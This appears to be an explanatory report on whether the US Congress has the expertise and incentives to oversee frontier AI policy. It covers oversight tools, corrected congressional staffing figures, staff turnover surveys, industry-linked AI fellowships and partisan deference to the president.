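# Can Legislatures Still Oversee AI Policy?

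## How a legislature oversees policy, and what it needs to do so

Legislative oversight means finding out what the executive branch and those it regulates are doing, and correcting it. The US Constitution does not explicitly give Congress this power, but the Supreme Court has inferred it from the power to legislate, because a body that writes laws needs to be able to gather facts. In 1792, a House committee investigated the rout of an army under General Arthur St. Clair and asked the administration for its papers. President Washington handed them over, but maintained that a president could withhold papers whose release would harm the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), both parts of his response still shape disputes between the branches.

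The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research office, defines oversight as reviewing, monitoring and supervising federal agencies and the way they carry out policy. This definition leaves out private companies, which matter at least as much as agencies when it comes to AI, but CRS adds that most of the same methods work on companies too.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named two styles of oversight in 1984. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects agencies routinely and on its own initiative, as the appropriations subcommittees do each year when they question agency heads about their budgets. Fire-alarm oversight begins when affected people, firms or journalists report a problem. In 2014, for example, CNN and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and deaths among veterans who were waiting. Both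 parties in Congress then investigated and passed a law. Fire alarms take less staff time than patrols, but they depend on someone outside Congress who can see the problem and is free to talk about it.

Legislative capacity is the staff, expertise, time, information and formal powers a legislature has to work with. The think-tank scholar Kevin Kosar (2020), in *Testimony on Congressional Capacity SCOMC*, called it "the human and physical infrastructure Congress needs to resolve public problems" and put people, both members and staff, at its center.

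A legislature delegates when it passes a statute that authorizes an agency to settle details the legislature leaves open. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, notes that Congress has often written a broad directive and let the agency's experts fill the gaps. A legislature defers when it could contest a decision but leaves it to the executive. The two can look the same from outside, since an official decides either way. But delegation requires a vote, and the statute can include conditions, deadlines and reporting duties, while a legislature can defer just by saying nothing.

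Lawyers also use "deference" to mean a court's acceptance of an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, argues that the ruling moves work from agency specialists to already stretched congressional offices.

To oversee AI policy, a legislature has to write rules, check how the executive applies them, and learn what companies are building and how they test it. These tasks require different people. Writing a rule takes drafters who understand the technology well enough to say what the rule covers. Checking an agency takes auditors and lawyers who know that agency. Learning what companies do takes a legal way to obtain technical evaluations and someone who can read them. In older industries, an agency with inspectors usually monitors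 the companies, and Congress monitors the agency. Where no such agency exists, Congress has to ask the companies directly.

### What each tool can compel

A statute binds both agencies and companies, but it is the hardest tool to use because both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. With a statute, Congress can create or abolish an agency, give it duties, or order firms to disclose information. Taking back delegated power is harder. For fifty years Congress wrote laws that let one chamber, or even one committee, cancel an executive decision, until the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress now formally needs a new law to reverse an agency's decision, but it has enacted hundreds of committee vetoes since, mostly in spending acts, and agencies have reason to respect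 them because the same committees set their budgets. Congress can also order the executive to give notice and wait. A 2015 law, for example, barred the president from lifting sanctions on Iran under a nuclear agreement until Congress had had 30 days to review the agreement.

Mistakes in drafting laws are expensive. In 2009 Congress paid to digitize medical records but did not address how hospitals would transfer them to one another. The Brennan Center considers this a costly oversight that slowed a $30 billion program.

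Agencies cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so appropriations give Congress a degree of control that few other tools match. Congress can set the amount, name the purpose, forbid particular uses and attach instructions. A 2006 spending act gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write security rules for high-risk chemical plants, and barred it from rejecting a plant's plan just because one particular measure was missing. Writing those instructions required a fair amount of knowledge about chemical plants. However, annual appropriations cover only about a third of federal spending, and they apply to a private company only where it takes federal money.

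Hearings compel little by themselves. Witnesses usually come by invitation, and House rules guarantee each committee member only five minutes with each witness. Lying to Congress is a crime, but a witness can be sincere and wrong, or vague, and then what members learn depends on who prepared the questions. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built for the border. There was evidence of technical problems by 2007, but as far as the Brennan Center could tell, nobody raised it in oversight, and Congress relied on Boeing's testimony that the technology was proven. Depositions probably suit technical subjects better because committee lawyers question a witness under oath, in private and at length. In the Congress that began in 2025, the chair of every standing House committee except Rules may order depositions.

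A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and it can be issued to private companies as well as officials. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, but nearly all Senate chairs need the consent of the committee's senior minority member. Subpoenas are hard to enforce. If a witness refuses to comply, Congress can refer the case for criminal prosecution, with a penalty of up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. When an official refuses on the sitting president's orders, the Congressional Research Service says there is "not currently a credible threat of prosecution". Congress can sue instead, but that is slow. The House's suit for testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, went from a three-judge panel to the full appeals court and back to the panel, which rejected it a second time on new grounds. McGahn testified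 by agreement in 2021, about two years after the subpoena.

In principle, Congress has more power to demand information from an AI developer than from the agency that deals with it, because a company cannot invoke executive privilege. The Senate showed its power over companies in the 2023–2024 Congress, when it authorized a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital chain. But a committee still has to know what to ask for, and its staff will not subpoena the results of a safety test they have never heard of. Most information reaches committees informally, through staff calls and voluntary requests, with a subpoena available if those fail.

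Only the Senate confirms nominees. It can make a nominee explain an agency's policies and give commitments before taking office. After the vote, it loses most of its leverage over that person, and many important officials never need Senate confirmation.

Congress also requires agencies to report to it, on a schedule or when certain events occur. CRS identified 3,359 reporting requirements that Congress enacted in 2017–2018. Because agencies write these reports about themselves, someone needs the time and knowledge to notice what is missing.

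Audits address that problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has a statutory right to gather information from agencies. The 73 inspectors general, independent auditors inside the agencies who report to both the agency head and Congress, also have this right. Neither GAO nor the inspectors general can order an agency to change anything, and they have no general authority over private AI developers. Audits also need specialists, because an auditor must know how AI models should be tested to judge whether an agency is testing them properly.

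### Who does the work

Members of Congress do little of this themselves. The House numbers below come from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), and are approximate because this CRS report counts names in the House telephone directory. GAO's numbers come from *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by its acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) numbers come from *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, by its director, Phillip Swagel. The figure for CRS itself is older and comes from the Brennan Center. The Senate has its own personal and committee staff.

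| Body | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| House members' personal offices | 6,680 (2023) | Constituents' problems, the member's own bills and votes |
| House committees | 1,170 (2023) | Drafting, hearings, investigations |
| CRS | 609 (2015) | Confidential research and legal analysis |
| GAO | 3,353 full-time equivalents (fiscal 2026); 3,210 in the 2027 request | Audits, program evaluation, technology assessment |
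| CBO | 274 (March 2026), shrinking to about 268 | Cost estimates, budget and economic analysis |

A member's personal office has about 15 people, and more than four in ten of them work in the home district. They hear about failing programs from constituents. This alerts them reasonably well to problems with veterans' care or late benefit checks, but constituents are probably less likely to call about an undisclosed model evaluation.

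Committee staff do the core work of oversight, and there are far fewer of them than in the 1980s. The 1,170 committee staff cover the whole of government. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles a good deal of technology legislation, had 88.

CRS, GAO and CBO are the support agencies, the nonpartisan bodies that serve Congress. CRS answers any member's questions in confidence and makes no recommendations. CBO estimates the cost of nearly every bill that leaves committee. GAO is by far the largest, and according to Brown, at least 95 percent of its resources go to congressional requests and mandates. It also writes technology assessments, which give legislators expert analysis of a technology's likely effects and the policy options. A 2025 assessment covered the environmental and human effects of generative AI. GAO's science and technology team had 157 people in August 2023, and AI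 is one of dozens of subjects it covers.

In parliamentary systems, the government is formed from the parliamentary majority, ministers usually sit in the chamber, and the civil service drafts most of the bills that pass. In Britain, a team of government lawyers called the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel writes them on instructions from the ministries. The executive therefore holds the expertise for writing rules, and members of parliament question and amend what officials have drafted. Parliament needs less drafting capacity than Congress as a result, but it depends heavily on the ministry for evidence, and a government with a solid majority seldom loses a vote.

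In Congress, members introduce bills and committees rewrite them. Agencies send drafts and comments, but the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, clears these first so that the administration has a single position. Congress typically does not see where an agency's experts disagreed with that position.

### Frontier AI and the bodies that handle it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. The definition is meant to change over time, since a model at the frontier one year is ordinary soon after. This makes it hard to write a fixed threshold into a statute.

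Several executive bodies handle AI policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, evaluates frontier models and works on standards. In the fall of 2025 it published an assessment of security risks in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, licenses exports of advanced chips. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy steers the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget oversees how agencies buy and use information technology.

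At a House Science Committee hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte called the Center a crucial hub for technical AI expertise in government and said that a forthcoming bill would write it into law. If that hub is in the executive branch, Congress has to rely on the people it is meant to oversee for its understanding of frontier models. An office that exists only by executive decision also has no statutory duties that Congress can hold it to, and the executive can rename, shrink or redirect it without a vote.

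### A test of meaningful oversight

The number of hearings and subpoenas is a poor measure of oversight. The border fence is one example, since Congress took testimony on that too. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) lists factors that seem to make oversight more effective: a persistent committee chair, cooperation between the parties, experienced investigators, the ability to get information, and follow-through. Overseeing AI also requires speed, which is not on the list. These factors can be condensed into four questions. A legislature needs a yes to all four, because a single no can undo the rest.

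1. Can it learn what is happening? It needs a legal right to the information or a source willing to give it, and it has to know enough to ask.
2. Can it understand what it learns? Someone who answers to the legislature must be able to judge a technical claim without taking the word of the company or agency that made it. This is where Congress failed on the border fence.
3. Can it act in time? McGahn's testimony came two years after the subpoena, too late for the Congress that had asked for it. Timely means before the decision in question becomes hard to reverse.
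4. Can it make its decision stick? The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. In 2025 President Trump removed a number of them without notice.

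## The view that Congress has lost the expertise it needs

A number of scholars and reformers think Congress no longer employs enough people with the expertise to judge technical claims. LaPira, Drutman and Kosar's *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020), a collection of essays by political scientists, makes this argument most fully. It argues that Congress passes fewer bills and oversees the executive less well than it used to, partly because it has neglected its own expertise for decades. Congressional staff are fewer, less expert and less experienced than the people they deal with in federal agencies and lobbying firms, so Congress depends on both.

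The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, publishes much of the data behind this argument. *Vital Stats*, a 2017 Brookings commentary by Curtlyn Kramer, describes how members cope when they are short of staff. They can rely on papers from interest groups, or vote without knowing much, as House Republicans did in May 2017 when they passed a health care bill before the Congressional Budget Office had estimated its cost. They can also write a vague law and let an agency work out what it means, but then Congress needs staff to check whether the agency did what members intended.

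At a House hearing on how to respond to the *Loper Bright* ruling, conservative and liberal witnesses all advised Congress to hire more people, according to a Roll Call article that Claremont McKenna College excerpted.

*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) applies the argument to AI. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house technology think tank, in 1995, and members have since had few good sources on new technologies besides the companies selling them. Moran advises Congress to "staff up".

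### How many people Congress has lost

Advocates of this view cite staffing figures that seem to conflict. Noveck told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staff are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that the support agencies (CRS, GAO and CBO) have shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the declines at 33 percent for committees since 1994 and 39 percent for the support agencies. Most of the disagreement comes from different starting and ending years, but the 45 percent figure is a mistake.

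The House committee counts below come from a CRS report by Petersen, and the Senate committee counts come from Petersen and Wolanin's CRS report *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (2023). The agency counts come from Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017).

| Staff | Starting count | 1994 | Latest in the series | Change from start | Change from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
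| House committees | 1,991 (1980) | 1,947 | 1,170 (2023) | −41% | −40% |
| Senate committees | 1,307 (1980) | 1,094 | 1,194 (2022) | −9% | +9% |
| Committees, both chambers | 3,298 (1980) | 3,041 | 2,372 (2022) | −28% | −22% |
| GAO | 4,905 (1975) | 4,572 | 2,989 (2015) | −39% | −35% |
| CRS | 741 (1975) | 835 | 609 (2015) | −18% | −27% |
| CBO | 193 (1975) | 218 | 235 (2015) | +22% | +8% |
| All three agencies | 5,839 (1975) | 5,625 | 3,833 (2015) | −34% | −32% |

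Noveck's figure of a 40 percent drop in committee staff is correct for the House, the only chamber her source covers. Senate committees have lost far fewer staff since 1980 and have grown since 1994. R Street's figure of 33 percent matches the drop in House committee staff from 1994 to 2016. By 2023, House committee staff had fallen 40 percent from the 1994 level.

A single year accounts for more than four-fifths of the decline in House committee staff since 1980. After Republicans won the chamber in the 1994 election and Newt Gingrich became Speaker, the number of committee staff in the House telephone directory dropped from 1,947 to 1,258. It recovered to 1,508 by 2010, then fell again.

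Because of this history, the choice of years matters. Kornberg and Whitehead (2026) report in *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress* that from 1997 to 2015, House committees lost 35 percent of their staff and Senate committees lost 15 percent. In the CRS counts, House committee staff barely changed between those years and Senate committee staff grew by about a quarter. Their percentages are much closer to the drop from 1994 to 1995, so the starting year is probably wrong. Mixing sources can also distort comparisons, because their counts differ. For 2015, Brookings (2017) lists 1,164 House and 951 Senate committee staff, while CRS lists 1,255 and 1,114.

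Noveck took the 45 percent figure from LegBranch's *Legislative Branch Support Staffing Down 45 Percent Since 1975*, a post that quotes Kramer's Brookings commentary. Kramer wrote that the three agencies had lost 45 percent of their combined staff between 1975 and 2015. She also wrote that GAO had changed the most, going from 4,905 people to 2,989, a fall of 39 percent. The three together cannot have lost 45 percent if the worst-hit agency lost 39 percent. Brookings' own counts add up to a fall of 34 percent. R Street's 39 percent matches the same counts from 1993 to 2013, when the agencies were near their smallest.

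All of these agency figures are also out of date. Reynolds and Ward (2026) updated the Brookings collection *Vital Statistics on Congress* in April, but its staff tables still end in 2015 or 2016. GAO and CBO have both grown since then, and if CRS has stayed the same size, the three agencies together now have about 27 percent fewer staff than in 1975. Starting from 1975 makes the decline look larger, because Congress had just been building up its own experts. CRS had more than doubled in five years, from 332 people in 1970.

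The corrected numbers still support the view that Congress has fewer experts, but the decline is smaller than advocates of that view suggest. It was worst in House committees, while some Senate committees that matter for AI have grown. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, went from 62 staff in 2013 to 71 in 2022.

### What the Congressional Capacity Surveys found

Staff counts do not show who works for Congress or how long they stay, so the political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira surveyed congressional staff in 2017 and 2019. Nearly 800 people answered questions about their backgrounds, careers, workloads, policy views and knowledge. Furnas and LaPira's *Congressional Brain Drain* combines the answers with long-run data on what Congress spends on itself.

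The average staffer had worked on Capitol Hill for 3.1 years. About 65 percent planned to leave within five years, and 43 percent planned to leave before the current two-year Congress ended, though some presumably stayed. Most staff who handled a policy area had only one or two years' experience, and about a third of legislative staff had not yet served through a full Congress. If turnover is still like this, many of the people who first worked on AI bills in 2023 have already left.

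They were also busy. More than 65 percent worked at least 50 hours a week, and the same share of senior staff worked at least 60. The average legislative staffer dealt with two to six issue areas a day. A staffer who covers AI alongside health care, trade and veterans' affairs can probably follow AI news, but will struggle to read a technical evaluation closely enough to find its flaws.

Salaries for legislative, communications and administrative staff fell after the 2007–2008 Congress, and House offices' hiring budgets fell by 10 percent between 2013 and 2017. New America's *Overworked and Underpaid*, a commentary on the report, describes staff who treat the job as a stepping stone out of Congress because of low pay, long hours and dreary working conditions. According to a LegBranch summary of the report, between 40 and 45 percent of staff expected their next job to be in the private sector,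 and about half of those, or roughly one staffer in five, wanted to become lobbyists.

The surveys' most useful result for this argument is that staff who had spent longer in Congress knew measurably more about its procedures and about important policy topics. Furnas and LaPira found this in both chambers, regardless of what staff worked on. They conclude that Congress loses knowledge by letting people leave so soon, and then has to get it back from lobbyists.

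Keeping staff longer could plausibly make them more knowledgeable, but the result does not prove it. People who know and care more about policy may be more likely to stay. If so, keeping everyone longer would raise average knowledge by less than the comparison suggests. Furnas and LaPira tested knowledge of Congress and general policy, and a staffer can learn a lot about budget procedure in ten years without learning how AI models are tested.

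In an earlier, more impressionistic survey, the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan group that works with congressional offices, questioned 184 senior staff in 2016. According to Good Authority's *Congress just doesn't know enough to do its job well*, their answers show a "huge knowledge gap" and an institution that can barely cope.

Members of Congress caused some of this loss themselves. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) uses payroll records to show that since the 1990s, House members have moved resources from legislative work to representing constituents.

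Conditions have improved since the surveys, but not by much. The House raised office budgets in 2023, and staff numbers rose quickly. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, which analyzes House payroll data, reports that budgets then stayed flat and staff numbers began to fall again in 2025. House rules have capped each office at 18 permanent staff since 1975, when the country had over 100 million fewer people, and few offices can afford even that many. Kornberg and Whitehead put a House member's office budget at about $1.5 million a year, which would pay 18 people about $83,000 each if all of it went to salaries.

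### Funding for 2027

Noveck calculates that funding for the legislative branch has grown by only 8 percent over the last decade, and that 27 percent of it now goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation. This leaves less money for analysts, and requests for police funding have been hard to refuse as threats against members have increased.

The fiscal 2027 bills continue this pattern. On November 12, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its legislative branch bill. Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that it would give the Capitol Police $965 million, nearly $83 million more than in 2026, and GAO $860 million, an increase of nearly 6 percent. In May, the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would cut GAO by 25 percent, leaving it with roughly $250 million less than the Senate bill would provide.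 GAO's own request already assumed about 140 fewer staff than in 2026, so a cut as large as the House's would probably undo all its growth since 2015.

The House bill would also stop GAO's head from suing a president who withholds money Congress has appropriated, unless Congress specifically authorizes the suit. The Senate bill has no such clause. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget law. The White House budget office replies that GAO has no authority over the administration because it is part of the legislative branch. GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025.

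The Senate bill is only a draft by the Republican majority. Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, says it still provides too little money for oversight of the executive branch. Stopgap funding runs out on December 11. Appropriators hope to finish some of the bills by then and leave the rest to the next Congress.

### Who in Congress understands AI

There seems to be no public count of congressional staff with technical training, and the evidence comes mostly from people who train or advise staff. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the AI publication Transformer that he sees "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right" (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*). His organization runs a training program for conservatives, so he has a reason to think they need one, but his account of what offices ask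 for is specific. He says staff come to him with no instructions except that their boss wants to "do something on AI".

These offices need help choosing a problem before they can use help with drafting. A few members, however, are writing detailed proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework for frontier models of nearly 270 pages, and every other office that votes on such a bill will need someone who can explain it.

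Noveck testified that Congress has no institution-wide AI training for members or staff, and that many use free, insecure AI tools because the approved ones are limited or unavailable. New Jersey, where she works, has given AI tools and training to almost 15,000 public employees. Such training is useful because it teaches people to use AI safely in an office, but overseeing a frontier developer requires different knowledge.

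Outside organizations fill some of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains people already in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship takes mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

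Fellowship programs can get a specialist into a congressional office in months. Congress would find that hard to do on its own because no congressional office can match the salaries that Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic pay. A fellowship also lets someone try government for a year or so without committing to a career there.

Critics object that the programs too often have ties to the technology industry. Even if everyone acts in good faith, whoever pays for a fellowship can influence which experts reach Congress and which problems they consider urgent, and a fellow who hopes to work at an AI company afterwards has a reason to avoid offending one. Hammond makes a similar point about Nvidia, which employs plenty of people who understand chips, but whose views on export rules are "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy".

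Kosar replies that the fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. He would still rather Congress did not need them, and asks why it is "leaning on the tech private sector" when it can hire technical people itself.

Hiring experts directly would settle who pays them, but not where they hope to work next. If roughly one staffer in five wants to become a lobbyist, some regular staff have a conflict of interest too, and it is less visible. It matters more whether anyone else in the building can check what the expert says. An office where only one fellow understands AI has to take the fellow's word, much as it would otherwise take the company's. Several experts with different backgrounds, some of them permanent staff, would be safer than a single expert with no industry ties.

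### Whether headcount measures knowledge

Much of this evidence counts people, which is a poor way to measure knowledge. GAO had 10,695 employees in 1947, more than three times as many as today, but many of them were clerks who checked government vouchers by hand. The larger staff doesn't show that Congress understood technology better then. GAO's science and technology team started with 49 people in 2019 and had more than tripled in size by August 2023. Those hires probably gave Congress more technical knowledge than the same number of general auditors would have.

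Software may let Congress do more with fewer staff. Noveck argues that staff can use AI to sort thousands of public comments in minutes, work that used to take teams of analysts months. This should free up time, but AI is less helpful for judging whether a developer's safety claims are true, particularly if the same developer made the tool.

But headcount can also make Congress look better off than it is. The House as a whole had slightly more staff in 2023 than in 1977, even though its committees had lost 38 percent of theirs. The growth was in leadership offices and especially in administration. In members' offices, interns now do much of the work. Awan finds that interns and other temporary staff make up about 19 percent of the House's workforce capacity, nearly as much as legislative staff, at 21 percent. More than 5,750 interns worked in members' offices in 2025. Most interns stay for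 a few months, and since 2009 only 13 percent have stayed in the House or returned to it.

The objection is right about the measure, but the better measures, experience and specialist training, look at least as bad where anyone has collected them. The objection does change what Congress would need to do. The committee staff who left in 1995 knew nothing about frontier models, so "lost" is not quite the right word for AI expertise, and hiring the same number of generalists today would not help much. Congress would need a smaller number of people who can read a model evaluation, in jobs good enough that they stay for years. The House is moving away from that at the junior level, where people have traditionally started a career in Congress. It had 1,883 permanent staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in 2016, and 1,574 in 2025.

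## The view that Congress lacks the incentive, not the means

Congress sets its own budget and staffing rules. Kosar asks why Congress borrows technical people through the AI fellowships when it could employ them, and the same question applies to its lost expertise in general. Technology companies pay more, but members decide what Congress pays. On this view, members have few experts because experts do little for them, and more money alone would not change that.

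The best evidence comes from House payrolls. Crosson and colleagues collected 236,000 quarterly payroll records from 1,090 House offices, covering 1993 to 2014 except for 2005–2006, when the records lacked informative job titles. Titles can also mislead, since a "staff assistant" may answer phones in one office and lead on policy in another. The study's research assistants therefore looked people up in the *Congressional Yellow Book*, a directory that lobbyists use to see which aide handles which issue. The study counted anyone with a policy portfolio as legislative staff.

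Each House member gets an allowance for salaries, rent, mail and other costs, and can divide it almost freely. The median office spent 27.1 percent of its allowance on legislative staff in the 1995–1996 Congress and 18.3 percent in the 2013–2014 Congress.

The drop was much smaller in dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the median office's spending on legislative staff fell from $230,869 to $225,768, while the allowance grew by about 45 percent, so members spent the increase on other things. Spending on legislative staff had risen to $316,245 in 2009–2010, but when the House then cut allowances, offices reduced spending on policy staff but spared employees who deal with constituents and the press.

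### Party competition or sabotage

Republicans cut committee staff and closed the Office of Technology Assessment soon after winning Congress, so it is reasonable to suspect that they cut Congress's expertise because they wanted a smaller government. A senior Democratic aide gave interviewers roughly that explanation, saying Republicans felt they had to cut Congress if they were going to cut anything else.

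Crosson and colleagues call this explanation "ideological sabotage". They compare it with the explanation that close competition for the majority drew members of both parties away from policy work. If sabotage is the main cause, the decline should be mostly in Republican offices. If competition is the main cause, both parties' offices should cut back, no matter which party runs the House.

| Comparison | Share of allowance spent on legislative staff | Difference between the parties |
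|---|---|---|
| Members first elected before and after the 1994 Republican victory | 26% before, 22.4% after; the gap would pay for about one legislative assistant | Not significant |
| Each new two-year election class | About 0.7 percentage points lower than the one before | Slightly steeper decline among Republicans |
| The same member's office over time | Fell as the years passed | Not significant |
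| First-term members in 1993–1994 and in later Congresses | 27.1% in 1993–1994, 21.2% later | No consistent difference |

Democrats won back the House in 2006 and had a large agenda, including what became the Affordable Care Act. If they had cut policy staff only because they were in the minority, they should have started hiring again. But the first-term members who arrived in 2007 and 2009 spent no more on legislative staff than the first-term members just before them.

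The results support the sabotage explanation more than Crosson and colleagues acknowledge. When Democrats controlled the House, their offices spent about 1.5 percentage points more of the allowance on legislative staff than Republican offices did, and the decline from one election class to the next was smaller among Democrats. Both differences are statistically significant, though the margins of error for those years are less reliable than for other years. A majority party also has more legislating to do, so the gap may have little to do with ideology.

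The similarity between the parties is stronger evidence against sabotage than for competition, because anything that pushed both parties the same way would produce it. Email and social media, for example, gave every office more constituents to answer. The payroll study doesn't directly measure how insecure a majority felt, so it relies on earlier research and interviews for that part of the argument.

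Each explanation may be right about a different part of Congress. Members of both parties cut their own policy staff office by office, without voting on it. One party's new majority made the committee cuts of 1995 and closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and a study of members' personal offices can't rule out sabotage in those cases. Those losses probably hurt technology policy more than the cuts to personal staff did.

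### Why policy staff are worth less to members

The competition explanation draws on work by two other political scientists. Frances Lee argued in 2016 that majorities in Congress have become insecure. Before 1994, Democrats had held the House for forty years, and since then either party has usually had a real chance of winning it at the next election. Because the majority has large privileges, members now care more about whether colleagues in other districts keep their seats. James Curry's 2015 book describes how party leaders came to dictate most major policy changes. Leaders know more about a bill than ordinary members do and control which bills reach a vote.

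For a member deciding whom to hire, the consequences follow in order:

1. Leaders write the major bills, so an experienced policy aide has few chances to change one.
2. A press secretary or a caseworker helps to hold the seat, and party leaders reward members who help the party win elections.
3. The policy work that remains is mostly keeping track of what leaders have drafted, which a recent graduate can do for much less money.
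4. The member hires the graduate and spends the savings on constituents and publicity.

Party leaders, meanwhile, increased their own staff by more than 200 percent.

A former Republican member close to Newt Gingrich said that Gingrich told members to leave their families at home in the district because it would improve their chances of re-election. The former member thought this was probably wise politically but "an absolute frigging disaster" for Congress as a legislature.

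A House member who wanted to hire a machine-learning specialist today would face the same choice. The specialist could improve a bill on frontier AI only if party leaders let the member work on the text, and the office would have one fewer person to help constituents.

Centralized leadership does not stop Congress from passing laws. Curry and Lee (2026) argue in *Congress as Problem Solver* that the polarized Congress still builds consensus and produces policy, a more positive view than most political scientists hold. Centralization probably harms oversight more than lawmaking, because oversight depends on many members and committees looking into different things.

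### Deference to a president of the same party

Party competition also affects how members use the powers they already have. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014. They report in Good Authority that these investigations took up nearly 12,000 days of hearings, and that Congress was consistently more willing to investigate under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers.

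The size of the difference depended on how polarized the parties were. From 1937 to 1980, a coalition of Southern Democrats and Republicans cut across party lines, and Congress routinely investigated presidents even when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Democratic chairmen investigated New Deal agencies, and the Democratic senator J. William Fulbright investigated President Johnson's war in Vietnam. In the more polarized periods before 1937 and since 1981, a president's allies in Congress have routinely ignored calls for serious investigations. They mostly agree with the president's policies, and their chances of re-election depend on the president's standing.

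Kriner (2009), in *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*, describes oversight as a conflict between strong partisan incentives and a weak institutional one. Each member benefits a little from a powerful Congress but gains little by defending its power alone. Investigations turn public opinion against a president, which gives the president's party a reason to avoid them and the opposition a reason to hold them even when there is little to find.

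Other researchers find the same pattern, with some exceptions. Parker and Dull's study of investigations from 1947 to 2004 found that divided government made them more frequent and longer in the House but not in the Senate, according to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014). Their later article, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, adds that House committees investigated more where statutes gave broad discretion. The pattern also appears in more recent data. Brookings' *House oversight of the executive branch* shows that the typical House committee gave less of its attention to overseeing the executive in 2021–2022, under unified Democratic control, than in 2019–2020, when Democrats held the House and Donald Trump was president.

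These are correlations, and periods of divided government could differ in other ways. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* (Lowande and Peck 2015) tests the incentive itself, using the Seventeenth Amendment, which in 1913 gave voters the power to elect senators in place of state legislatures. House elections did not change, so the House serves as a comparison. The paper reports that the Senate became much more likely to investigate presidents of the other party after the amendment. This is some of the strongest evidence that elections drive investigations, although it comes from a time when Congress had far fewer staff and the executive branch was much smaller.

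Some oversight continues under unified government. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, find that committees also use these periods to revisit policies made under a past president of the other party. Congress has used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it overturn new agency rules by a fast procedure, in a similar way. Before 2017, it had used the law successfully only once. King (2025), in *Governing by Decree*, notes that when Republicans then held both Congress and the White House, they used it to reverse fourteen of President Obama's rules. Members can evidently find the time and knowledge to scrutinize agency rules when those rules were made under the other party.

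### The spending and tariff disputes of 2025

If Congress were failing mainly for lack of expertise, it should do better on subjects it understands very well, such as its own budget. *Not with a Bang but a Whimper* (Kriner, 2026) describes President Trump's challenge to Congress's control over money in 2025. By summer, according to Democratic appropriators, the administration had frozen or canceled more than $400 billion that Congress had approved. A 1974 law lets a president ask Congress to cancel spending. The administration asked it to cancel $9.4 billion, and Congress agreed to nearly all of that. The administration never sought approval for most of the other frozen or canceled money.

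Trump also imposed tariffs under an emergency law that no president had used for tariffs before. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the tariffs could raise $3.3 trillion over ten years. Congress knew about both disputes, had its own agencies' analysis and had time to act. Yet by the end of 2025 its formal response was, in Kriner's words, "virtually nonexistent". In October, four Republican senators joined the Democrats in voting to end the tariff emergency, but House Republicans indicated that they would block the measure.

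Congress had resisted more in the past. In 2019, twelve Republican senators voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. The number of congressional staff changed far too little over the next six years to explain the difference.

Trump had a stronger hold on his party in 2025 than in 2017. Lee (2026), in *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy*, points out that there were 23 House Republicans from districts Trump had lost in 2017 and only three in 2025. Speaker Mike Johnson owed his position largely to Trump's support. Republicans who had opposed Trump on major issues were also more likely than others to face a primary challenger and to lose.

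Fear may not be the main reason members defer to the president. In *Political Realignment and Congressional Deference to Donald Trump*, Stonecash (2026) argues that after decades of realignment, the president and congressional Republicans depend on largely the same voters and so want similar policies. If he is right, some of what looks like deference is agreement, and members would behave the same way without threats.

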